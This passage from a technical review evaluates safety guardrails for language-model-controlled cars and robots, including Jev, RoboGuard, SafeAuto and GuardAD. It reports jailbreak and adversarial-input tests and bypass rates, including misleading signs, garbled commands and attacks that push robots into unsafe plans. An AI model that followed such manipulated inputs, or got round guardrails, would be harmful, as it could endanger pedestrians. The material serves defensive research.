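Ordinary code then applies thresholds that the researchers fixed before testing. The system refuses a command if its probability of being unsafe is at least 0.8, and holds it for clarification if that probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. It ignores commands that are probably unrelated to driving and carries out all other commands. The text of a declined command never reaches the step that chooses the manoeuvre, so it cannot affect later driving.

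Qu and colleagues tested this on 138 commands in English and Chinese. Jev blocked all 23 unsafe commands and none of the 105 safe ones, with a median time of 0.136 seconds. Two GPT models also blocked every unsafe command, but they took 0.77 and 1.49 seconds, and one blocked 4.1% of the safe commands. The other ten commands were borderline, with no agreed right answer. Jev held 30% of these for clarification and refused none.

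The result is encouraging, but 23 unsafe commands is a small sample. A check that missed one unsafe command in ten would still have a 9% chance of blocking all 23. Most of the unsafe commands also stated the dangerous action openly, such as running a red light, and the researchers acknowledge that they barely tested adversarial wording. The system passes each accepted command to the driving step word for word, along with a standardised version, so any unsafe wording the check misses also reaches the driving step. Passing on only the standardised version would prevent this, but the car might then follow unusual requests less well.

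Jev also runs on a remote server, and its owner can change it between versions. A carmaker would need a fixed copy in the vehicle, both for the safety case and for places with no mobile signal.

### Cleaning up corrupted text

Command text can also be corrupted before it reaches the model. *ReasonBreak* found that this made both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 drive worse in simulation. The corruption left the meaning intact, so the researchers could try to restore the original text before the model read it.

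They did this with a text normaliser, a short program that applies the same rules to every input:

1. It converts the text to lower case.
2. It removes everything except letters, digits and spaces, and tidies the spacing.
3. It compares each word with a small fixed vocabulary and replaces near misses with the closest match.
4. It restores the minimum of formatting.

The researchers decided against using a language model to correct the text because it would be too slow for real-time driving. They also rejected a filter that measures how improbable a text is, because someone has to choose the cut-off and the filter can discard a damaged instruction but can't repair it. The normaliser adds almost no delay and always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easy to test.

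With the defence, the success rate for changing the model's overall reasoning fell from 83.6% to 42.8% in tests on recorded scenes. A scene counted as a success if any one of many attempts worked, so these rates overstate how often a single garbled command would work. Other defences are still needed, because about half of the successes remain. The researchers say this defence does not address attackers who adapt to it, changes in meaning or attacks through the camera.

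If a street name is missing from the small vocabulary, the normaliser might replace it with a similar word and produce a clean instruction to go somewhere else. A safer version would correct only driving words and leave names to the map software. Shorter inputs also help. When the researchers cut the text from 29 tokens (words or parts of words) to 12, the success rate for degrading the planned path fell from 33.6% to 15.4%. A developer can get some of this benefit by removing standing instructions that the model does not need.

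Both Alpamayo models largely ignored malicious instructions given as clean text. The average error of the planned path was 0.84 to 0.88 metres with malicious wording and 0.93 metres with neutral wording, so the malicious text did not make the driving worse. This does not necessarily mean that the models refused the instructions.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions affect driving at all by running the same scene twice with opposite requests, both safe and feasible, such as turning left and going straight on. A model passes only if it carries out both. In 30 such pairs set in reconstructions of real roads, neither Alpamayo 1.5 nor Alpamayo 2 Super passed any, though Alpamayo 1.5 never left the road or collided. In a separate set of artificial scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 passed 1.04% of the pairs.

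A model that hardly responds to safe instructions will also hardly respond to malicious ones. This unintentionally protects pedestrians for now, but developers are working to make models more responsive because passengers want cars that do as they ask. A carmaker should therefore repeat its tests with malicious instructions whenever a new version follows ordinary ones better.

You and colleagues also tested six cases in which a request conflicted with safety. One model, LMDrive, stayed safe in five, but it gave a proper safe refusal in only two of those and avoided the danger in the other three without completing the response the test required. Across six models, none of the 24 trials that called for a fallback or a safer alternative succeeded. Six cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the results suggest that the guardrail has to supply the safe alternative itself.

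### How RoboGuard turns general rules into constraints

A program cannot check a path against a rule as general as "Do not harm anyone." *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which translates such rules into precise constraints for the scene around the robot and then checks the plan against them.

Before the robot is used, an engineer gives RoboGuard a short list of rules and a description of what the robot can do. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

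While the robot works, its perception software keeps a map of nearby objects and places and how they connect. RoboGuard passes this map and the rules to a separate language model, called the root of trust, which writes the constraints. This model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak aimed at the robot's planner has no direct way to reach it.

The protected model goes through the rules one at a time, writes down how each applies to the scene and expresses the result in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, never or eventually. If the map contains a person, for example, the model may write:

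G(¬goto(person_1))

G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to that person. RoboGuard joins all the constraints with "and", so a plan has to satisfy every one.

RoboGuard then converts the constraints into an automaton, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them, and follows the proposed plan through it step by step. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the constraints. This stage doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, and it is mathematically guaranteed to reject any plan that breaks a constraint. The guarantee does not cover constraints that the protected model got wrong or left out.

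For the crosswalk, the constraint could be:

G(occupied(crosswalk) → ¬proceed(crosswalk))

The car must not drive across the crosswalk while someone is on it. The plan "yield, then proceed when clear" passes, and "proceed" fails if the map contains a pedestrian. But while the van hides the pedestrian, the map contains nobody, so "proceed" passes too.

A RoboGuard test on a real robot shows the same dependence on perception. The researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first there was nobody on the robot's map, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let it explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added the constraint and blocked the next plan. That was soon enough for a small robot indoors. A car should have the crosswalk constraint ready before a pedestrian appears, so that ordinary code then only has to change "occupied" from false to true.

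In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues tried 70 harmful requests in each of three settings. With the most effective jailbreak, the robot executed unsafe plans in 92% of cases without RoboGuard and in fewer than 2.5% with it. An attacker who fully knew the guardrail's internal state raised the rate with RoboGuard to 5.2%. In one set of tests, removing the protected model's written reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%, because the model missed some constraints and got others wrong.

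On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 jailbreak attempts and let through all ten safe tasks. Ten tasks are too few to reveal much about false positives, since a guardrail that wrongly blocked a fifth of all safe tasks would still let through ten in a row about one time in ten. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that RoboGuard needs an accurate, up-to-date map and that temporal logic may not suit systems whose safety depends on continuous motion. Cars are such systems, and because the crosswalk constraint contains no speeds or distances, a car could obey it until a pedestrian steps out and then be unable to stop.

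### Six guardrails under the same attacks

RoboGuard's developers tested it on their own tasks, as most developers do. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, with the language model GPT-4o planning its actions. They used 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones, and combined the unsafe tasks with five known kinds of attack. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of attacks ended in physical harm in the simulator.

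The table gives averages over the five attacks. For the two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, it uses the text-only versions. The delay is the guardrail's own processing time during a safe task, and the last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 50 km/h.

| Guardrail | What it checks | How it decides | Bypass rate | Attacks ending in harm | Delay per household episode | Distance at 50 km/h |
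|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | Trained classifier | 40.0% | 20.1% | 0.12–0.60 s | 2–8 m |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | Trained classifier | 33.1% | 19.7% | 0.12–0.60 s | 2–8 m |
| MADRA | Instruction | Debating models | 22.1% | 13.4% | 9.72 s | 135 m |
| RoboGuard | Plan | Rules that a language model adapts to the scene | 82.1% | 23.9% | 7.59 s | 105 m |
| AgentSpec | Each action | Fixed rules | 80.5% | 35.6% | 0.00 s | 0 m |
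| RoboSafe | Each action | Rules that a language model writes for each action | 7.2% | 5.8% | 22.81 s | 317 m |

Every guardrail reduced harm, and RoboSafe reduced it most. But RoboSafe also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.3% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.8% with no guardrail. AgentSpec wrongly blocked only 3.4% of safe instructions and took almost no time, but three-quarters of the harm still happened.

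Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by averaging five scores for protection, usability and speed, which puts the text-only Llama Guard input check first and RoboSafe last. This average is a poor way to choose a guardrail for a car because good scores for speed and usability can offset harm. To protect pedestrians, it would make more sense to set maximum levels of harm and delay, then choose the guardrail with the fewest false positives among those that meet both limits. On these figures, a strict limit might rule out every guardrail.

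The results also depend on which model the robot uses. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3.2, MADRA's bypass rate rose from 22.1% to 47.9% and RoboSafe's from 7.2% to 22.5%. RoboSafe still blocked 74.9% of safe instructions. A developer who changes the driving model therefore needs to test the guardrail again, even if the guardrail stays the same.

RoboGuard's bypass rate of 82% means that it intervened in only 18 of every 100 attacks, yet harm fell by 24 per 100. Wang and colleagues credit its replanning, which can steer the robot to a safer plan. That could explain the gap if they counted some attacks that ended in a revised plan as bypasses, but their definition of a bypass seems to rule this out. Some of the gap may also be chance variation between runs. Anyone comparing guardrails needs to know how the testers counted revised plans.

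### Why developers' own results look better

In tests by its developers, Ravichandran and colleagues, RoboGuard cut the number of unsafe plans the robot executed by a factor of 40. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it only halved the number of attacks that left a simulated home in a harmful state. Many attacks on the household robot in that comparison failed even without a guardrail, so there was less harm to prevent.

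The tasks probably matter more. RoboGuard's developers used a robot that moved around and inspected things, and tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour that mostly depended on where it went. Their three rules suited those behaviours well. The household tasks covered ten kinds of risk, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. These dangers often come from combining two harmless objects, such as a fork and a microwave, which a rule about keeping away from people does not prevent. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it fits what RoboGuard does.

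Driving resembles the first experiment in that most of the danger to pedestrians comes from where the car goes, but it differs from both experiments in speed. So neither 2.5% nor 23.9% is a fair estimate of how often a car with RoboGuard would carry out a dangerous plan.

The gap is even wider for RoboSafe. Before each action, it looks up similar cases in a memory of past hazards and writes a short program to test whether the action is dangerous in the current scene. It also checks recent steps for anything left undone, such as turning off a stove, and adds a corrective step if needed. Its developers' paper, *RoboSafe* (2025), reports that robots using it still completed 89% of safe tasks, with a running time of 0.15 seconds compared with 0.13 without it. Wang and colleagues measured a completion rate of 11.3% and a running time of 22.81 seconds.

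Both groups used the same household benchmark and simulator, with GPT-4o planning the actions. But without a guardrail, the robots completed about 96% of safe tasks in the developers' tests and 64.8% in the comparison, so the surrounding software must have differed a lot. The 0.15 seconds covers verifying and carrying out an action, but probably not the time the language model takes to write the code. A carmaker should time the whole process, from the arrival of a plan to the verdict.

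### Why camera images weakened the classifiers

In the comparison, adding the robot's camera image to the text made both classifiers worse at stopping attacks. The bypass rate of Llama Guard's input check rose from 40.0% to 54.5%, and that of EMBGuard's from 33.1% to 64.1%. The image also weakened both plan checks, and it weakened all four checks when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the planner.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the picture dilutes the warning signs in the text. Most of a household image shows ordinary furniture, which pushes the classifier towards answering "safe". The false positive rates support this, because adding images made the classifiers block fewer safe tasks as well as fewer attacks. Llama Guard's plan check wrongly blocked 11.7% of safe tasks with images, down from 21.7% without them, and EMBGuard's wrongly blocked 19.4%, down from 31.1%.

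The same could easily happen on a street. A pedestrian emerging from behind a van fills a small part of an image that otherwise shows an ordinary road. An image can also contain printed text, so someone with a sign could influence both the guardrail and the driving model. Wang and colleagues recommend weighing the text input more heavily, or checking the text and image separately and comparing the results. For a car, the measured positions and speeds of nearby people are a better source than an image.

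### What delay and false alarms mean in a moving car

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 8 metres in 0.6 seconds and about 105 metres in 7.6 seconds, before any braking. The delays in the table are totals for a whole household task, not measurements on a car. RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds, for instance, covers every action in the task. A car's computer, a shorter prompt or a smaller model could change the figures considerably. The delays are still useful for ruling out designs, because a guardrail that takes seconds to respond cannot save someone who steps into the road.

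How much a delay matters depends on what the car does while it waits. While the guardrail checks a request to change destination, the car can stay on its approved route, so a few seconds do no harm. If the car starts following a new path before the check finishes, the result may come too late. The worst arrangement would make braking wait for approval. Slow guardrails should therefore be used only for decisions that can safely wait, and never for a command to brake for a person.

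False positives also add up faster in a car. A taxi passenger may give five instructions in a trip, so a false positive rate of 3% would cause one wrong refusal in about seven trips. But if a car produces ten plans a second, a check that wrongly rejected 1% of them would interrupt the drive every ten seconds on average, so a rate that is tolerable for instructions can make a plan check useless.

Jev-AD shows how a check late in the process can still be quick. Every half-second, the system considers up to five actions, such as speeding up or changing lanes. For each action, a small language model predicts how nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds. Ordinary code then calculates whether the car would collide with them and how close it would come, and Jev uses these results to choose an action. In simulated motorway merging, this reduced the share of runs with a collision from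 26.0% to 2.4%, and each decision took about 0.25 seconds. GuardAD, which the next section describes, also works on individual driving decisions but corrects them with traffic rules.

A simple prediction that every other vehicle would keep its speed and direction was enough to bring collisions down to 2.8%. Most of the benefit came from giving the decision model the consequences of each action instead of a list of coordinates. This makes it easier to prove that such a check works, because a constant-speed calculation is much easier to verify than a language model.

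However, the simple version raised more false alarms about braking. It assumed that the car behind would not slow down, so it often classed stopping as dangerous. When passengers asked the car to stop, it did so in only 90 of 100 cases, but in all 100 when the prediction model allowed for the other driver's reaction. On a simulated roundabout, the car took 8.3 seconds to stop instead of 2.2. Such a false alarm could be fatal if a pedestrian is in the lane, so testers should count wrongly blocked braking separately from other false positives.

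These experiments included no pedestrians, and the system received the exact positions of all vehicles from the simulator. Jev was instructed to avoid dangerous actions but could still choose them. It followed the instruction in 98.7% of the decisions where a safe action existed, and Qu and colleagues note that a hard filter would be easy to add. A filter would have changed little in their merging tests, where only one of 12 collisions followed a choice that broke the instruction. In eight of the others, a car was trapped near the end of a slip road, and every available action had looked dangerous for several steps. A car that passes a parked van too fast can also be left with no safe plan for a guardrail to approve.

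## Correcting the model's driving decisions with traffic rules

A driver must give way to someone on a crosswalk, whatever a passenger has asked for. A guardrail can check the manoeuvre the language model has chosen against definite rules like this one. If the manoeuvre breaks a rule, SafeAuto and GuardAD, two research systems for driving, prompt the model to choose again.

### SafeAuto's fixed rules

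*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from the California Driver Handbook and uses GPT-4o to turn them into logical formulas. One formula requires the car to stop or slow down if there is a stop sign. An image detector looks for traffic lights and signs, and a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight, works out the most probable correct action. If this action contradicts the driving model's choice, SafeAuto adds a suggestion such as "The ego vehicle should stop" to the question and asks the model again.

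On BDD-X, a dataset of recorded drives, better training and examples from similar past drives cut the share of decisions that broke a traffic rule from 11.6% to 5.9%. The traffic-rule check then cut it to 4.5%. These figures count rule violations in the model's answers and don't directly measure collisions.

SafeAuto's rules cover lights, signs and lane lines, but not people. Its vocabulary includes a pedestrian-crossing sign, but no rule uses it. At a crosswalk with no traffic light, the rules would give SafeAuto no basis for correcting a decision to "proceed".

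### How GuardAD handles a person stepping off the kerb

*GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about other road users and combines evidence over several steps. Suppose the driving model has decided to keep going at the crosswalk from the earlier sections as the person steps off the kerb beside the parked van.

GuardAD's perception software lists the road users visible in the front camera image, with their positions and directions of movement. For the first 1.4 seconds, the list contains the van but no pedestrian. Then the person passes the van's outer edge, and the software adds a pedestrian ahead on the right, moving towards the lane.

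GuardAD turns this list into true-or-false statements, called predicates. "There is a pedestrian ahead on the right" and "that pedestrian is approaching" are true, while "the light is red" is false. Other predicates describe the model's decision, such as "the car is decelerating", which is also false.

Rules then turn combinations of predicates into constraints on the car. The paper gives the example of a cyclist approaching from the front, which means the car must slow down or stop. A matching rule for the pedestrian would be:

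Front_Right_Pedestrian_Approach ⇒ Decelerate ∨ Stop

The arrow means "activates" and ∨ means "or". The constraint "slow down or stop" is now active for this step.

A single camera image can mislead, so GuardAD also looks at which constraints were active in the last four steps. It scores each possible set of current constraints with a log-linear formula:

p(Ẑₜ | Zₜ₋₄, …, Zₜ₋₁) ∝ exp( Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(Zₜ₋₄, …, Zₜ₋₁, Ẑₜ) )

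- t is the current step.
- Zₜ₋₄ to Zₜ₋₁ are the sets of constraints that were active in the four previous steps.
- Ẑₜ is a candidate for the set of constraints that should apply now.
- k numbers the rules about how constraints develop over time.
- fₖ counts how many times the recent steps and the candidate together satisfy rule k.
- wₖ is the weight of rule k.
- Σₖ adds up the weighted counts, and exp raises the number e to that total, so the result is always positive.
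- p is the candidate's probability given those four steps, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each candidate's score by the sum of all the scores gives the probabilities.

Suppose, with invented weights, that each of the last four steps adds 1.5 to the total for keeping the "slow down or stop" constraint if the constraint was active, and 0.5 to the total for dropping it if not. If the constraint was active in two of the four steps, the totals are 3 and 1, and the probability of keeping it is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 88%. The probability falls to 50% with one active step and about 12% with none.

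This memory helps if the detector loses the pedestrian for a moment, because the earlier steps keep the constraint active. But the window ends one step before the present, so the formula, taken literally, gives no weight to a pedestrian who has just appeared. With the invented weights, the constraint would become the more likely candidate only after two steps with the pedestrian in view. At ten steps a second, that would use 0.2 of the 0.48 seconds available on a dry road. A developer could avoid this delay by applying any new pedestrian constraint immediately and using the history only to decide when to lift it.

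The weights also make GuardAD less strict than RoboGuard, which requires plans to satisfy every constraint. In GuardAD, evidence from other rules can outweigh a rule about a pedestrian.

Once GuardAD has inferred that the car should "slow down or stop", it compares this with the model's decision to keep going and finds a violation. It then has GPT-4o write a short corrective prompt from a fixed template, to the effect that a pedestrian is approaching and only slowing or stopping is allowed. GuardAD adds this prompt to the model's original text input and runs the same driving model again. If the new answer is "stop", the car can brake. GuardAD doesn't change decisions that break no constraint.

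### Accident rates on dashcam videos

Zhang, Yue and colleagues tested GuardAD on a benchmark that Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty (2025) introduced in *VRU-Accident*. The benchmark contains 1,000 real dashcam videos of accidents and near-accidents, 730 involving pedestrians and 270 involving cyclists. It also has 6,000 multiple-choice questions on topics such as what caused the accident and how to prevent it.

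The benchmark does not include an accident rate, so the GuardAD paper adds one. Two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen-3, each judged whether each driving model's output would lead to an accident. The table shows the share of cases in which each judge predicted one.

| Driving model | No guardrail (GPT-4o) | SafeAuto (GPT-4o) | GuardAD (GPT-4o) | No guardrail (Qwen-3) | GuardAD (Qwen-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
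| DriveLM | 64.1% | 56.1% | 35.6% | 81.3% | 32.8% |
| Dolphins | 89.3% | 67.2% | 32.5% | 92.4% | 41.4% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 53.9% | 50.0% | 43.1% | 56.3% | 49.1% |

GuardAD did better than SafeAuto with every model, but the benefit varied a lot. The rate fell by 57 percentage points for Dolphins and by only 11 for EM-VLM4AD. A carmaker can't assume that corrections would help its model as much as they helped Dolphins.

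These figures are the judges' opinions of the models' written answers. The car in each video had already hit or narrowly missed someone, and no answer could change the recording. The judges' figures for DriveLM without a guardrail also differed by 17 points. GPT-4o also wrote the corrective prompts, so it might favour answers that repeat its own wording. Qwen-3 did not write these prompts in the main tests and still found fewer accidents with GuardAD for all three models, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Human reviewers could check a sample of the verdicts.

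Another problem is that every video shows an accident or a near-accident. A model that always answered "stop" would probably score well, and the test would not measure how often it stopped for no reason. GuardAD's developers also tested it on ordinary driving questions from a dataset that shares the name DriveLM. GuardAD raised the average answer score, as graded by GPT-4o, by three points out of 100. It evidently did not make the answers worse, but this score does not measure the false positive rate.

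In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) found that four vision-language models answered on average 46.9% of the benchmark's questions correctly without seeing the videos and 62.6% with them. Guessing would give 25%. A good score on the questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has noticed the pedestrian. This finding does not refute GuardAD's results, because the accident rate is a different measure.

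### Closed-loop driving and the pedestrian test

Zhang, Yue and colleagues ran DriveLM with and without GuardAD in closed-loop tests, where the model's decisions control the simulated car. They used the CARLA driving simulator and the test routes of *Bench2ADVLM* (2025). A route counts as a success only if the car completes it without violations. With GuardAD, the success rate rose from 8.46% to 12.32%, which their paper reports as a 45.6% improvement. The gain is less than four percentage points, and the car still failed on almost 88% of routes. The success rate doesn't distinguish collisions with pedestrians from other failures.

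The researchers then set up a scene in the same simulator in which a pedestrian suddenly rushes into the car's lane. An experienced driver faced the scene 20 times from a real vehicle connected to the simulator and collided in 35% of the trials. The researchers later fed the recorded observations to DriveLM, which had a collision rate of 65% alone and 40% with GuardAD. Each condition had only 20 trials, so DriveLM with GuardAD had just one more collision than the driver.

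The comparison with the driver is also unfair, because neither version of DriveLM controlled the car. The researchers counted a collision as avoided if DriveLM output "stop", or GuardAD triggered a stop, within the 2.5 seconds before the recorded collision time. A car travelling at 40 km/h on a dry road needs about 9 metres to brake to a halt, a distance it covers in about 0.8 seconds at that speed. A "stop" half a second before impact would therefore have come too late, but still counted as avoiding the collision. A decision to slow down did not count, even though it could have made an impact less severe or given the person time to get clear.

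The scoring rule gives credit for a stop that GuardAD "triggers", but in the method the paper describes, GuardAD can only request a stop. A fairer test would count the model's second answer when it arrives and then let the simulated car brake.

### The model still makes the final choice

A corrective prompt works only if the model follows it. As published, GuardAD does not check the model's second answer, so if that answer is also to keep going, GuardAD does not stop the car.

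GuardAD uses this design to preserve the model's ability to complete its task, and compares it with stricter versions. One version forced a cautious action, such as stopping, whenever GuardAD found a violation. DriveLM's accident rate was 28.7% with that version and 35.6% with the corrective prompt. The difference of about seven points is a rough estimate of how much the accident rate rises when the choice is left to a model that nobody has manipulated.

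The forced stop scored 38.2 for task performance, compared with 52.2 for the prompt and 42.4 with no guardrail, so the researchers call it less practical. But these scores are GPT-4o's grades for the answers, in videos where someone was about to be hit. They are a poor reason to prefer the prompt when a person is in the lane. A high measured rate of needless stops in ordinary traffic would be a better reason.

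Another version removed the forbidden actions and took the model's highest-scoring remaining choice. Its accident rate was 40.3%, so asking the model again worked better. SafeAuto combines the two approaches for multiple-choice questions by deleting the options that break a rule and then asking the model again.

The weakness is more serious when someone has manipulated the input. GuardAD adds its correction to the original input and removes nothing, so the model produces its second answer from both the correction and the misleading sign or instruction it followed the first time.

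The study also tested three published attacks, but only on DriveLM and the dashcam videos. Under these attacks, the accident rate with GuardAD rose from 35.6% to between 50.6% and 52.6%. Without a guardrail, it was between 81.1% and 83.1%. GuardAD kept much of its benefit, but the judges' verdicts still implied an accident in about half of the cases.

These results don't show why the protection weakened. The manipulated model may not have followed the corrections, or GuardAD may have missed more of the dangers. To tell which happened, a tester would have to record how often GuardAD issued a correction and how often the model followed it, then repeat the attacks with the forced stop. The paper reports neither those counts nor that test, and it doesn't describe an attacker who knows that GuardAD is there. The numbers also need confirming, because the rate rose by an exact whole number of percentage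 points for all five set-ups and all three attacks. Separate runs over the whole benchmark would hardly ever produce that pattern.

A developer could keep the corrective prompt without leaving the final choice to the model. The car would begin to slow as soon as GuardAD found a violation, and the model's second answer would determine only how the car continued. If that answer broke the same constraint or arrived late, the car would keep braking. Some filters go further and override the model. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* by Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), a rule for pedestrians limits the throttle and brake command directly.

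### Sudden appearances and missed detections

The GuardAD paper sorts DriveLM's remaining accidents by cause. Ten runs over 1,000 videos gave 10,000 cases, and the table shows how many GPT-4o classified as accidents.

| Cause | No guardrail | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user suddenly appeared or changed direction | 1,316 | 1,178 | 451 |
| The model broke an explicit traffic rule | 1,395 | 617 | 369 |
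| The model made another unsafe decision | 1,302 | 1,363 | 1,055 |
| Other causes, including errors in turning the scene into predicates | 2,400 | 2,456 | 1,685 |

SafeAuto more than halved the rule violations but did little about sudden appearances, as one would expect from its rules. GuardAD cut accidents from sudden appearances by two-thirds, which is the strongest evidence that its rules about people and cyclists are useful. However, 451 such accidents remained, in a test that did not require the car to brake in time.

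Both kinds of rule helped lower DriveLM's accident rate. The rate was 48.3% with only the rules about traffic signs and the car itself, 53.5% with only the rules about other road users, and 35.6% with both.

Like RoboGuard, GuardAD cannot protect a person its perception software misses. Li and colleagues warn that driving models may also fail to detect pedestrians. GuardAD's separate perception software could catch some of those errors, but glare or a dirty lens could cause a common-cause failure, in which both systems miss the same person. GuardAD also uses only the front camera, so when the car turns into a side street, someone crossing that street may be outside the image.

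The forced-stop version always acted when GuardAD found a violation, yet 28.7% of cases still ended in an accident, which suggests how much these gaps matter. In those cases, GuardAD either found no violation or found one too late for a cautious action to help, in the judge's view. Driving models that followed GuardAD's corrections more reliably would not fix either problem. An assessor should ask how often GuardAD misses pedestrians, broken down by distance, lighting and how much of the person is visible. The benchmark has limited data on some of these conditions, with only 127 of its 1,000 videos filmed at night.

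### The delay of a second query

On a server with eight data-centre processors, DriveLM took an average of 1.36 seconds to answer without GuardAD and 1.77 seconds with it. For Dolphins, the average rose from 2.75 to 3.54 seconds. Zhang, Yue and colleagues call the added delay small, but these averages include answers that needed no correction.

When GuardAD finds a violation, the car has to wait for DriveLM's first answer, then for the prompt to be written, then for the second answer. If both answers take the average time, the wait is at least 2.7 seconds, and a car at 40 km/h travels 30 metres in that time. The pedestrian comes into view when the car is 14 metres from the crosswalk, so even the first answer would arrive too late.

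Newer models are much faster. At the speed NVIDIA reports for Alpamayo 2 Edge, two queries would take 0.32 to 0.38 seconds. On a dry road, this would leave just over 0.1 seconds to detect the person, check the rules and get the brakes working. On a wet road, where the car has only 0.16 seconds, the second answer would come too late.

GuardAD uses GPT-4o to word its prompts. Ordinary code could easily do this instead by selecting a prewritten sentence for each constraint, which would reduce the delay and remove the need for a connection to an outside service. The second query would still cause a delay, so GuardAD, like other slow guardrails, suits decisions made well ahead, such as whether to slow down before reaching a parked van.

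### Applying the rules before the model decides

A developer can avoid the second query by giving the model the relevant rules at the start. In *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that a rule can be relevant to a scene without applying to it. For example, a rule about crossing pedestrians is relevant near any crosswalk but applies only if someone is crossing. Their system first checks whether all of a rule's conditions hold in the scene, then passes the result to both the vision-language model and the path planner. Skipping the second query saves time, but the model can still disregard the result of the check.

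Rules can also shape the model during training. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, encoded parts of the United Kingdom's Highway Code, including a duty to yield to pedestrians at zebra crossings. The model proposes several actions for the same scene, and a simple motion calculation projects where each would take the car. Each action's reward goes up for every rule it satisfies and down for every rule it breaks. A penalty for departing from an expert driver's action keeps the model from earning rewards by driving strangely.

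On simulated scenes held back from training, the best version raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%, with no violations of the yielding rule. The car needs no second query because the rules were already applied during training. But a separate vision-language model described the scenes for both training and scoring, so failing to yield to a pedestrian it missed would not have counted as a violation. The trained model also controls only throttle and steering, not the brake. The yielding check required it only to begin slowing down, not to stop before the crosswalk.

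## Limiting the final command so that the car can still stop

However the model was trained or corrected, it controls the car through throttle, brake and steering commands. Just before the car carries out these commands, a safety filter replaces any that would leave it unable to stop for a person. The filter doesn't query the model again, so it avoids the delay that made GuardAD too slow to protect the pedestrian behind the van.

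### Why the source of a bad command does not matter

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to these filters, describes one that takes the vehicle's current state and the main controller's command and outputs a safe command. For a car, the state has to include its speed and the positions of people nearby. The filter does not use the passenger's words, the text on a sign or the model's written reasoning.

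Suppose the model commands 40% throttle 20 metres before an occupied crosswalk. It may have followed a fake sign, misread a real one or missed the person. The car would move the same way in all three cases, and the right correction is always to brake. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) therefore describes safety filters as a way to protect a system regardless of which controller it uses. A developer can build one without a list of known jailbreaks, and it does not become obsolete when a new jailbreak is discovered.

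*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested this idea in the CARLA simulator by hiding an obstacle in the car's lane from the learned driving software. With that software alone, the car hit the obstacle in every run. When the researchers added a separate safety layer, the car braked. Each run ended once the car had stopped, so the test doesn't show whether it could have continued its trip.

A filter based on distances and speeds also misses some errors. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that such filters are not designed to detect a misunderstood direction or an object the model invented. For example, a car that takes the wrong turning at a safe speed passes the check.

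An assessor should judge the filter by its performance in the places where it works worst, among those where the car is allowed to drive, as well as by its average performance, because an attacker can choose a crosswalk where the filter detects people late.

### The distance a car needs to stop

The car stops in two stages. The first is a delay, t, while the system detects the person, computes a command and builds up brake pressure. The car still travels at its original speed, v, during this delay, so it covers a distance of vt.

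Then the car brakes at a constant deceleration, a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2. Multiplying the two gives a braking distance of v²/(2a). The total is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car moving at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) travels 6.9 metres during a delay of 0.5 seconds before braking. If it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it travels another 16.1 metres, so it needs about 23 metres to stop.

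If a person appears 15 metres ahead, only 8.1 metres remain when the brakes take effect. The speed at impact is √(v² − 2as), where s is the remaining distance:

√(13.9² − 2 × 6 × 8.1) ≈ 9.8 metres per second, or about 35 km/h

A filter can't prevent this collision after the person appears, because full braking is already the strongest command it can give. Nor is 15 metres an unusual distance, since the pedestrian behind the van came into view at 14 metres. The car has to be going more slowly before then. Solving the stopping formula for speed gives the highest speed from which it can stop in a distance d:

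v = √(t²a² + 2ad) − ta

If a person is 15 metres ahead, the car can travel at up to 39 km/h and still stop just short of them. At 50 km/h, it would hit them at 35 km/h.

The stopping distance depends heavily on the delay and the braking. *Mitigating Vulnerable Road Users Occlusion Risk Via Collective Perception* (2024) uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and comfortable braking of 3.2 metres per second squared. With those values, a car at 50 km/h needs 51 metres to stop, so a planner should begin ordinary stops long before the filter has to act. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) write in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* that braking can fall below 1 metre per second squared in winter. At 1 metre per second squared and with the original half-second delay, the car needs 103 metres.

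### Slowing down before anyone appears

The hazard analysis already requires the car to pass a parked van slowly enough to stop for someone who steps out. Graubohm and colleagues wrote a formula for this that lowers the speed limit as the car nears a place where someone could be hidden from view.

The car can avoid hitting such a person with its front either by stopping before it reaches them or by passing before they reach its path. For a car at constant speed, the hardest case is a person who would reach its path just as the car arrives at that point.

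Suppose the person comes into view at a sideways distance g from the car's path and walks at speed w. They need g/w seconds to reach the path, and the car covers vg/w in that time. The car must be able to stop within this distance:

vt + v²/(2a) < vg/w

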